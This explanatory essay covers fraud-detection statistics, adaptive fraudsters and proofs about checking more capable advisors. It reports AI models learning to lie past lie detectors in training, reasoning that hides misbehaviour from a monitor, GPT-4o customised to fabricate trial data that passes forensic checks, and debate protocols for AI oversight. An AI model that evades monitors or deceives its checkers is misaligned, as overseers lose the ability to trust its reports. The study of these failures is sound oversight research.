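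Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models by weighing the benefit of catching each fraud against the cost of flagging each honest company. Even the best models flagged over 100 honest companies for each fraud they caught. All seven were too expensive for financial auditors to use, even among companies where misreporting was more likely.

Investors, however, could benefit from the M-score, and from the F-score if they set a high threshold. False alarms do less harm to investors than to accounting firms, because an investor who wrongly avoids an honest company can usually buy shares in another, while a firm that wrongly suspects a client has to do extra work or risk losing the client. Several models were also worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations. Beneish has an obvious interest in the M-score's success,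 but the finding that accounting firms should not use it counts against his own model too.

Beneish argues in *M-Score model remains most viable means of predicting corporate fraud* (2022) that it is better to compare models by their costs than by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). A model's AUROC would be the same whether half of all reports were false or one in a thousand, but the number of honest companies investigated would be very different.

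Some of the apparent false positives may be undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If the same is true of misstated reports, and the F-score flags the hidden ones as often as the known ones, there would be about 47 wrong flags for each right one instead of over 140. That is still too many for most auditors to investigate.

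More recent models use more data. *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning*, by Parker, Jiang and colleagues, reports a model that predicts misstatements one and two years ahead better than earlier models. One of its most useful inputs is whether a company is foreign. This may improve the predictions, but being foreign does not contradict anything in a company's accounts. The model also predicts misstatements in general, which can be honest mistakes rather than fraud.

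Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025) combined the F-score with a new score based on Benford's law in *Catch me if you can*. The combination was more accurate than the other models they compared. Digit tests and the F-score both flag some honest companies, but often for different reasons, which is probably part of why combining them helps. A digit test, for example, can flag an honest company because its amounts fall in a narrow range.

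### Combining two tests

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) are false. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 80 of the false reports and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged reports are false.

The auditor applies a second, equally accurate test to the flagged reports. If the tests are independent, the second one flags 80% of the 80 false reports, which is 64, and 5% of the 495 honest ones, which is about 25. About 72% of the reports that fail both tests are false. But the auditor now misses 36 false reports instead of 20.

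The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before any test, the odds that a report is false are 1 to 99. A false report is 16 times as likely as an honest one to fail the test, since 80% divided by 5% is 16. One failure therefore raises the odds to 16 to 99, and a second independent failure raises them to 256 to 99.

The second multiplication works only if an honest report that fails the first test is no more likely than other honest reports to fail the second, but often it is. If a company buys a competitor late in the year, its accounts may include all of the competitor's unpaid bills but only a few weeks of the competitor's sales. The M-score and the F-score both use unpaid bills, so both may flag the company for the same innocent reason.

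The table shows what happens when the second test repeats more of the first one's mistakes. The second test still flags 5% of all honest reports and 64 of the 80 false reports that failed the first test.

| Share of the 495 honest reports that also fail the second test | Honest reports that fail both | Share of double failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 72% |
| 20% | 99 | 39% |
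| 50% | 248 | 21% |
| 100% | 495 | 11% |

In the last row, the second test clears 16 of the false reports and none of the honest ones, so the share of flags that are correct falls below the original 14%.

The hedge fund flags also have this problem. A fund that owns property may have both few losing months and little correlation with the stock market because its managers seldom revalue the property. Failing both tests is then not much more suspicious than failing one. A depository's record can also be wrong, but not because of slow property valuations. An outside record is therefore often a better second test than another calculation on the advisor's own figures.

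An auditor who is more worried about missing a fraud can investigate every report that fails either test. If the tests are independent, this catches 96 of the 100 false reports, but it also flags about 965 honest ones, so only 9% of the flagged reports are false. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that accounting researchers usually care far more about avoiding false positives than misses, which makes their results less useful to people for whom a miss is expensive.

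### Choosing what to investigate

None of these flags is strong enough evidence to accuse anyone, but they can help an auditor decide which reports to investigate. If an investigation always finds the truth, investigating reports at random pays off only when catching a fraud is worth more than 100 times the cost of an investigation, because only 1% of reports are false. In the example, that threshold falls to just over 7 times the cost for reports that fail one test, and to 1.4 times for reports that fail two independent tests.

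An auditor can run simple calculations on every report, compare the flagged ones with outside records, and save full investigations for those that conflict with the records. In Madoff's case, checking outside records would have required little more than sending a letter that the SEC's examiners had already drafted.

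## When the fraudster knows the test

GRIM, Benford's law and the M-score are public, so anyone who plans to invent data can look them up and run them on the fake data before submitting it. Publishing a test therefore limits it to catching people who have never heard of it or don't bother to run it.

The flags also become less reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, one test flagged 80 false reports and 495 honest ones. If half the fraudsters learn to pass it, the test flags only 40 false reports but still flags 495 honest ones. The share of correct flags then falls from about 14% to about 7%.

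Most fraudsters may still be careless. In Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson says that "low-skill fabricators" commit most data fraud. He argues that people who don't know what realistic data look like won't know how to ask an AI model for them. He said this in 2023, and a more capable model could supply the missing knowledge.

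An informed fraudster can copy the pattern that the auditor expects, for example by making first digits follow Benford's law. This is easy, but it makes only the copied property look genuine.

Generating data from a realistic model takes more knowledge. The fraudster describes how real patients or shipments behave and has a computer draw cases from that description, so that the averages, spreads and digits are all realistic at once. The data will still look wrong wherever the description is inaccurate. The random number generators in Hartgerink's experiments were a crude version of this method, and it is unclear how much they helped.

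A fraudster can also take real data and change a few values, which leaves nearly everything an auditor could measure intact. The first-digit test missed most of the simulated importers who had faked only a fifth of their declarations, even though they were not trying to imitate Benford's law. Changing only a few values limits how big a lie the data can support, but it may be enough to move a p-value from .06 to .04.

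### Traders who imitate Benford's law

Some of the researchers who simulated those importers have since studied traders who know what customs officers look for. In *Statistical Detection of Adversarial Compliance With Benford's Law* (2026), Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues assume that such a trader picks first digits at the frequencies Benford's law predicts and makes up the rest of each number some other way. They set out the method in an earlier version, *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025).

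Moving the decimal point in a declared value of 4,730 euros gives 4.73, which has a first digit of 4 and a remainder of 0.73. The remainders in honest declarations also follow a pattern. Small ones are more common than large ones, because an amount has to grow by 50% to get from 1.0 to 1.5 but only by a third to get from 1.5 to 2.0. If Benford's law holds for the whole number, the chance that the remainder is below u is the sum of log10((d + u)/d) over the first digits d from 1 to 9. For u = 0.5 this is 54.7%, compared with 50% for a trader who spreads the later digits evenly.

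The remainder also depends slightly on the first digit. It is below 0.5 for 58% of honest values that begin with 1, but only 51% of those that begin with 9. A trader who chooses the first digit and the remainder separately removes this connection, even if each follows the right pattern by itself. But the correlation is only 0.056, so an auditor would probably need thousands of declarations to notice that it was missing.

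One of the new tests compares all of a trader's remainders with the honest pattern and measures the largest gap. Another builds on an existing test that uses a property of Benford's law. If an auditor moves the decimal points so that every value lies between 1 and 10, then groups the values by first digit, the nine groups should have about the same total, because values with higher first digits are rarer but larger. The existing test checks these totals, which depend on all the digits. Barabesi and colleagues subtract the ordinary first-digit score from its result, leaving a score that depends almost entirely on the later digits.

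They combine the two new tests by taking the smaller p-value, and use simulated honest traders to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. The table shows how many manipulating traders each test caught in 5,000 simulations, with 500 declarations per trader. The lognormal distribution is a common model for sums of money, and the wider it is, the more closely the digits of numbers drawn from it follow Benford's law.

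| Source of the later digits | First-digit test | Two-digit test | New combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread numbers | 1.0% | 4.7% | 56.4% |
| Lognormal, width 0.3 | 1.1% | 45.1% | 99.6% |
| Lognormal, width 0.4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| Lognormal, width 0.5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| Lognormal, width 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

The first-digit test flags manipulators here no more often than honest traders. The combined test does far better, but its advantage shrinks as the later digits become more realistic. A trader who reads about the combined test can therefore take more care over those digits. Barabesi and colleagues have published their code, so the trader could also use it to check whether the figures pass.

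Honest traders who round their prices can also fail the test. The combined test flagged all the honest traders when every value had only two significant digits, and about 2% of them when values had three. To test a real trader, Barabesi and colleagues therefore simulate honest traders who round as often as that trader does.

The tests were applied to two traders whom customs investigators in an EU country considered suspicious. One of them, Operator A, had 290 distinct values whose first digits fitted Benford's law well, with a p-value of about 0.6. The test based on group totals gave a p-value below 0.0001, indicating that the later digits did not fit.

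Operator B had 2,298 distinct values but only about one product for every 20 transactions. Honest traders with so few products usually depart from Benford's law, so it is odd that Operator B's first digits fitted it closely, with a p-value of 0.58. The combined test gave a p-value of 0.004. The poor fit of the later digits is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest trader with few products might also fail the new test if Benford's law is a doubtful standard for such traders.

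Barabesi and colleagues do not claim that either trader cheated. They write that lawful features of a business could also affect the digits, and that the results only show where customs officers should look more closely.

### Fake trials from language models

In 2023 the ophthalmologists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial and published the result in *JAMA Ophthalmology* (described in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results*, 2024). The model produced records for 300 patients who had supposedly received one of two kinds of corneal transplant, with better results for one kind. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both.

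Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature*. Some patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The patients' eye measurements before surgery were also unrelated to those afterwards.

A post on the blog Science Surf, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, lists further flaws. No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial, and surgeons had apparently performed routine operations at weekends. Wilkinson and Lu also reported the lack of a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery as a sign of fraud, but the blogger would not have expected a strong correlation, so this may not be a sign of fraud. An auditor who knows nothing about eyes could spot the weekend operations but could not judge whether the correlation should be strong.

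GPT-4 made these errors because nobody had told it to avoid them. Taloni pointed out to Hanson that the exercise used one simple prompt, and that a real fraudster could fix each problem with another prompt. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a later model. The researchers had it invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 checks on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. They then customised the model with detailed instructions for evading such checks. The 12 datasets it produced showed only 14 signs (5%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

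The remaining 14 signs may not mean much either. If each check wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, 304 checks on genuine data would produce about 15 signs. However, some checks, such as comparing names with sexes, should flag real patients much less often, and Taloni and colleagues still found suspicious features in the other eight datasets. The experiment still shows how quickly a fraudster can use a list of known flaws as instructions for what to avoid.

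A model has more trouble getting a property of the data right when nobody mentions it. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026) was motivated by privacy rather than fraud. The researchers gave three recent models the averages, standard deviations and ranges of measurements from 1,000 hip fracture patients, but not the correlations. They asked each model for 1,000 artificial patients with medically plausible relationships between the measurements.

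Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages almost perfectly. The correlations were less accurate, as these two examples show.

| Correlation between | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Claude's dataset also included 24 patients who received more rehabilitation than Japan's payment rules allow for the length of their stay. An auditor could catch that with simple arithmetic, but would need real hip fracture data to notice the wrong correlations. Each model had only one attempt, with no feedback, so a fraudster who kept correcting the output could probably do better.

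A detector can also fail when fraudsters who know nothing about it switch to a newer model. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) collected about 1,000 real papers on language processing and had GPT-4o write a similar number with invented results. The fake tables had conventional headings, but their numbers were unusual for tables of that kind and too tidy, with repeated values and steady progressions.

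A detector trained on these features caught 93% of new fakes by GPT-4o while wrongly flagging about 5% of human papers. With the same settings, it caught only 22% of fakes by GPT-5.2. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883, because the detector still gave most GPT-5.2 fakes higher scores than most human papers, but few exceeded the threshold that about 95% of human papers stay below. The detector also scores each paper by its typical table, so it can miss a single invented table in an otherwise genuine paper.

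### Training against a detector

An AI model can adapt to a test without learning that the test exists. Developers often train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that score well. If a lie detector influences the scores, training favours both honest answers and lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated whether a model trained with a lie detector learns to be honest or to evade the detector. They used 65,000 conversations in which the model has some facts and a user asks about them. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the facts the model has. The detector looks for signs of lying in the model's internal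 activity instead of checking its answers for consistency, but training could teach a model to evade a consistency check in the same way.

Cundy and Gleave simulated human reviewers who like pleasant lies unless the detector exposes them. They give an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share s of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − s) − s, or 2 − 3s. A model that could not tell which lies would escape detection should prefer the truth once the detector catches more than a third of them.

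The results were very different when the model could learn by trial and error. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. With one that caught 57%, 93% of its answers were lies, and nearly all of these got past the detector. Since 57% is well above a third, the model must have learned which lies would pass. The share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of them.

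Models that learned only from prepared pairs of answers lied much less, probably because they never tested their own lies against the scoring system. Their rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of sensitivity.

Penalising the model for straying from an earlier, mostly honest version of itself also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same template of a note of caution and then a vague report.

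Many of the lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend training only with detectors that catch over 90% of lies, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted. They used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and are unsure what would happen with larger ones. Detectors work better on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn how to evade them.

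Something similar can happen when developers penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which a monitor read the model's reasoning during training and penalised plans to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The model's reasoning changed in ways that avoided setting off the monitor. An auditor who looked only at the monitor's results could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

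### Defences that delay and defences that cost

Even when an auditor keeps a test secret, fraudsters learn about it from its results. Suppose each fake has an independent 20% chance of passing, and a fraudster can submit a new one after each rejection. The chance that at least one gets through is 67% within five attempts and 89% within ten. Training a model against the test gives it thousands of attempts. Even a detector that developers keep out of training can gradually lose its value if they discard every model that fails it and release the first that passes.

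Keeping the test secret therefore mostly delays fraudsters in adapting to it. The delay is longer if the auditor limits the number of attempts and doesn't explain rejections, but then honest people cannot easily challenge a wrong flag.

Using many tests makes lying harder, because the fraudster has to get many properties right at once. But the tests need different weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck all miss plausible fake data if the fabricator calculates the statistics correctly. Each extra test also adds false positives. Twenty independent tests that each flag 1% of honest reports will together flag about 18% of them, unless the auditor requires stronger evidence before each test flags a report.

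Using many tests makes fraud harder, but how much harder depends on the fraudster. Someone who knows little statistics may give up, while an advisor who knows the subject better than the auditor may need only a better model of the data to pass. For some kinds of test, mathematicians have proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass.

An auditor can also choose tests at random after the advisor has submitted a final report. Suppose there are 100 possible checks and a fake would fail ten of them. If the auditor always uses the same five, the fraudster only has to fix those. If the auditor picks five at random, the fake has a 42% chance of failing at least one, and if the auditor picks 20, the chance is 90%. Random choice forces the fraudster to prepare for all 100 checks, but it does not help against a fake that would pass them all. When the checks are simple calculations,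 the auditor might as well run every one. Random choice is more useful when each check takes a lot of work, like tracing a receipt or visiting a supplier.

Checking outside records is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on the fraudster being ignorant or unskilled. Even if Madoff had known exactly how the depository's records worked, they would still have shown that he didn't own the shares. The fake eye trial wasn't in any trial registry, as the Science Surf post notes. To pass a check against good outside records, a fraudster has to alter them, bribe someone who keeps them or actually do the work.

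Mo and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of the drug ivermectin in which reviewers checked, among other things, whether researchers had registered each trial in advance and obtained ethics approval. These checks led them to exclude over 40% of the candidate trials. However, honest researchers sometimes forget to register a trial, and a fraudster can register one that will never take place, since the registry controls the date of the entry but the fraudster writes its contents.

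Original data supplied by the advisor are not an outside record either. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and did no better than chance. An auditor may need the instrument's files or the physical samples. *Scientific slop* (2026) notes that such verification is slow and expensive, while generating plausible data is cheap.

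Random selection can reduce this expense. An auditor could pick 20 of a trial's 1,000 patients after the researchers submit their data and ask the hospitals for those patients' records. If 10% of the patients are invented, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are invented, the chance is 18%. A fraudster who knows about this procedure still can't predict which patients the auditor will pick, but has a reason to invent fewer patients.

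## What can be proved about checking a more capable party

For a few kinds of check, mathematicians have proved whether an advisor can get false claims past the auditor. Some of these checks catch nearly every false claim, even if the advisor is far more capable than the auditor and knows exactly how the check works, but an advisor who knows nothing about the subject can pass others.

### Two scrambled networks

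A network is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a chart of who knows whom. Two networks are the same, or isomorphic, if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Trying every relabelling quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, since 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

Suppose an advisor claims that two large networks differ. If they were the same, the advisor could prove it by handing over the relabelling. Proving that no relabelling exists looks much harder, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give a simple method:

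1. The auditor secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks.
2. The auditor shuffles the labels on its points and shows the advisor the result.
3. The advisor says which network it came from.

If the networks differ, the shuffled one matches only one of them, so an advisor with enough computing power can always tell which one it came from. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the advisor can only guess. However intelligent the advisor is, a false claim passes one round with probability 1/2 and all ten of ten rounds with probability 1/1024.

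An honest advisor who can tell the networks apart never fails the check. Ten rounds catch 99.9% of false claims, and because this figure is proved, more careful fraudsters can't lower it. But an advisor who is honestly mistaken about the networks will fail as often as a liar.

An investor could use the same idea to test a geologist who claims to know rock from one deposit from rock from another. The investor would remove the labels from the samples, mix them up, and ask the geologist which deposit each came from. Passing would show that the geologist can distinguish the rocks, but not that either deposit contains gold.

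The method depends on a precise claim and a hidden random choice. Because "different" has an exact meaning, the auditor can disguise a question and still know the right answer. The auditor then checks the advisor's answer against a coin toss that the advisor can neither see nor change. Goldreich and colleagues note that without randomness the questions would add nothing, because the auditor could check only claims that the advisor could have proved in a single written document.

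The auditor's coin toss doesn't always have to be secret, as long as the advisor commits to something beforehand. Suppose an advisor claims that two networks are the same but wants to hide the relabelling that turns one into the other. The advisor shuffles one network and gives the result to the auditor, who openly tosses a coin to pick one of the originals and asks how to relabel it to get the shuffled version. An honest advisor can answer for either original. If the originals differ, the shuffled network matches at most one of them, so a false claim fails at least half the time. Katz shows in *Lecture 17* that open coin tosses can also replace secret ones when the claim is that two networks differ.

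Similar methods work for far more than networks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that an auditor with limited time can check any computation that uses a reasonable amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long. The task must have an exact mathematical definition, and the advisor may need enormous computing power to answer.

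### Checking answers at random points

An auditor may want to check a whole program rather than one claim. Suppose a program takes a row of switches, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should report whether an odd number of switches in a fixed set are on. Such a function f is called linear and satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for any two rows x and y, where rows are added switch by switch and 1 + 1 counts as 0.

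For example, let f be the sum, modulo 2, of the first and third of three switches, each set to 0 or 1. Then f(101) = 0 and f(011) = 1. Adding the inputs position by position, modulo 2, gives 110, and f(110) = 1, which equals 0 + 1.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this rule into a test. The auditor picks x and y at random, asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks that the first two answers add up to the third. Let δ be the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make f linear. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that f fails each round with probability at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. If δ is at least 10%, f has at most a 0.6% chance of passing 100 rounds.

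If f is linear, then f(y) + f(x + y) equals f(x) for every y, so the proof treats the sum for each y as a vote on what f(x) should be. If the test fails less than 2/9 of the time, more than two-thirds of the votes agree at every x, and the winning values form an exactly linear function. That function can differ from f on only a small share of inputs.

However, f may be close to the wrong linear function. A program that always answers 0 passes every round, because 0 + 0 = 0. So does one that always returns the value of the second switch. The test shows that f is close to some linear function, but not which one. Similarly, a forecaster can be consistent without the forecasts being any good.

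The auditor needs some ground truth to identify the right function. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the auditor can work out the right answers for ten random inputs, a wrong linear function has only a 1/1024 chance of matching them all. The chance is the same even with 1,000 switches, which have 2^1000 possible settings.

The auditor could instead work out the right answer for each input with just one switch on, since these answers determine the whole function. But the program's few errors might be at exactly those inputs, so the auditor can find the value at an input z by asking about a random x and about x + z, then adding the answers. If f differs from a linear function on 1% of inputs, this gives that function's value at least 98% of the time.

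The proof assumes that each answer depends only on its own question. An advisor who sees x, y and x + y together can pass the check by inventing the first two answers and giving their sum as the third.

### Two advisors who cannot communicate

Questioning two advisors separately stops each from adjusting its answers to match the other's, and lets an auditor check claims that would be hard to check with only one advisor. Suppose two advisors claim they can colour the points of a network red, green and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The auditor wants to check this without reading the whole colouring.

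Asking one advisor for the colours at the ends of a line shows little, because a liar can name two different colours every time without having a complete colouring. With two advisors, the auditor picks a line at random, asks the first for the colours at both ends, and asks the second for the colour at one of those ends, also chosen at random. The second advisor does not know which line the auditor picked.

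If no valid colouring exists, the second advisor's answers must give the same colour to both ends of at least one line. When the auditor picks that line, the first advisor must either break the rule or contradict the second advisor about at least one end. In a network with 1,000 lines, the auditor catches them in at least one round in 2,000 on average, so they have less than a 1% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds undetected.

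Planning their answers together beforehand doesn't help the advisors, because there is no valid colouring for them to agree on. Most lies are easier to coordinate, because a false story can be as consistent as a true one. Two people who falsely claim to have had dinner together, for example, can agree on a restaurant beforehand.

More sophisticated methods need far fewer questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a way to encode a solution so that an auditor who reads only three bits of the encoding has a substantial chance of detecting a false solution. They also describe earlier work on "cross-examination", in which the auditor questions copies of the same AI model in separate conversations.

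### Debates about human judgement

People often want advice on questions that have no exact definition, such as whether a contract's clauses are clear. For these questions, computer scientists represent human judgement as a black box, which an auditor can consult but nobody can describe mathematically. The general guarantees for checking a single advisor do not hold when judgement is represented this way.

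Suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of unclear clauses in a 10,000-clause contract is odd or even. One wrong judgement about a clause would reverse the conclusion, and an auditor who checks a few hundred clauses would probably miss that error.

A rival advisor could point out a faulty step. In the debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one AI model writes out every step of its argument and another may point to a step it considers wrong. A human judges only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a computation with about a million simple logical steps, it is enough for the judge to read 20 bits to identify the disputed step and three more to check it.

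The 2023 protocol assumes that the models can write out an argument that a careful person could check in full. It also assumes that the models predict human judgements accurately, that those judgements are right, and that at least one debater is honest. If the second model ignores the first one's errors, the judge never sees them.

The 2023 debate guarantee holds even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power, because the honest model has the whole argument available to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate also assumes the two models are equally able, which is true of some debate protocols but not of this one.

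A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement between human judges. Suppose a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because of a flaw. It must also predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the other model objects, the auditor asks the raters, and the first model wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the review, provided that small shifts in their opinions have a limited effect on the conclusion. But even if a one-point shift in opinions changes the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements for a single dispute. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but it would need its own proof.

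Chen and colleagues show that some claims can be checked without a rival advisor. Suppose a conclusion would still hold if up to 5% of the judgements behind it were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% of those judgements must be wrong, so a random sample of 60 judgements has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Their full protocols are more complicated, partly because an advisor may also lie about which questions the argument depends on.

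### When nobody can find the false step

Writing out a complete argument can take a great deal of work. In other debate protocols, the first model splits its claim into parts, the second disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for a human to judge. A dishonest model can split its claim so that nobody can find the false part.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an honest and a dishonest model debating whether the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The dishonest model claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both models can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The honest model can tell that one of the claims about the ranges is false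 but can't identify which, so it loses.

In their protocol, the second model, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of choosing one to dispute. The first model, called the prover, then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They split that part and continue. The prover gains points for correctly identifying errors and loses points for getting their direction wrong. Most rounds include a consistency check, which compares the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the claim's parts. A human judges the last part.

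Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If that part also splits into ten with the same uncertainty, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding the false part where neither it nor the estimator can find it.

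The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, meaning one that isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, the claim that a majority do has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of error and exactly one step is wrong each time, the proof always fails.

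In a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). The estimator can limit any prover's average reward to the share of questions that prover answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. A prover that often lies therefore earns less. The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, but an honest prover whose only argument is unstable may lose. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs to proof checkers.

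The guarantee applies on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It may also require a very powerful estimator. The upper bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, this factor is over a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure used to construct it needs the right answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

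### Forecasters who know nothing

Forecasts are harder to check because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. An auditor can instead test calibration, for example by checking whether it rains after about 70% of the forecasts that give a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it.

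Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example in which the auditor checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The forecaster starts by saying 50%. After that, they say 100% if the sum of past forecasts is lower than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% if it is higher. The sum and the number of rainy days always differ by exactly half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather was.

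These forecasts would usually fail a full calibration test, because it might not rain on the days with a 100% forecast. Any fixed rule will be badly calibrated if it rains whenever the rule gives less than 50% and stays dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can get as close to perfect calibration as desired, whatever the weather.

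The forecaster can do this by hedging between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, but on fewer than 50% of those with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. Rain would make the record worse for the 40% forecast and better for the 50% forecast, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, these effects roughly cancel out on average.

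Calibration tests also fail to stop experts who know the truth from lying. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines how much such an expert can gain while still passing. Suppose half of all stocks have an 80% chance of rising and half have a 20% chance. An analyst knows which are which and earns a commission whenever a client buys a stock. If the client buys every stock that the analyst says has at least a 50% chance of rising, the analyst can give them all a 50% chance. Half of them will rise, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the client buys twice as many stocks as with honest forecasts.

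### Why better tests also fail

The obvious solution is a stricter test, but Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a fully informed expert is likely to pass a test, a completely uninformed one can find a way to pass it too. Olszewski and Sandroni generalised this result. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The test rarely rejects the truth. Whatever process produces the data, an expert who reports the true probabilities fails with probability at most ε.
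- The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts that the expert has made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni call such a test future-independent.
- The expert knows the test, or knows how likely the auditor is to choose each possible test.

Under these conditions, an expert who knows nothing can randomize its forecasts so that it fails with probability at most ε + δ, for any δ > 0. If the test rejects the truth 5% of the time, an ignorant expert can have at least a 94% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are and however long the auditor collects data.

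The proof treats the test as a game between Nature, which chooses the outcomes, and the expert, who chooses a forecast for every possible situation. The expert wins if the auditor never rejects the forecasts. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the expert could copy them, whatever they were, and win with probability at least 1 − ε, by the first condition.

The minimax theorem shows that, in games like this, a player who can choose at random can do essentially as well without seeing the opponent's strategy first. So some random mixture of forecasts does almost as well against every possible sequence of outcomes. To apply the theorem, Olszewski and Sandroni use the second condition and limit the expert to a finite list of possible forecasts in each period. This limit lowers the expert's chance of passing the test by an arbitrarily small amount, the δ in the result.

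Under the third condition, even choosing tests at random doesn't stop an expert who knows the odds of each test and can find the right mixture. An expert who doesn't know those odds has a harder task, because no mixture is safe against every test of this kind.

### Ways around the theorem

An auditor can compare two experts instead of testing one. Each day, the auditor divides the probability the first expert gave to what happened by the probability the second gave, and multiplies the first expert's lead by the result. If the first gave rain an 80% chance and the second gave it 50%, rain multiplies the lead by 1.6. If one expert always reports the true probabilities, the other has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting ahead by a factor of 20, whatever strategy they use. But if both are ignorant, one can still win. The auditor also has to observe the outcomes, unlike in schemes that reward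 advisors for predicting each other's answers.

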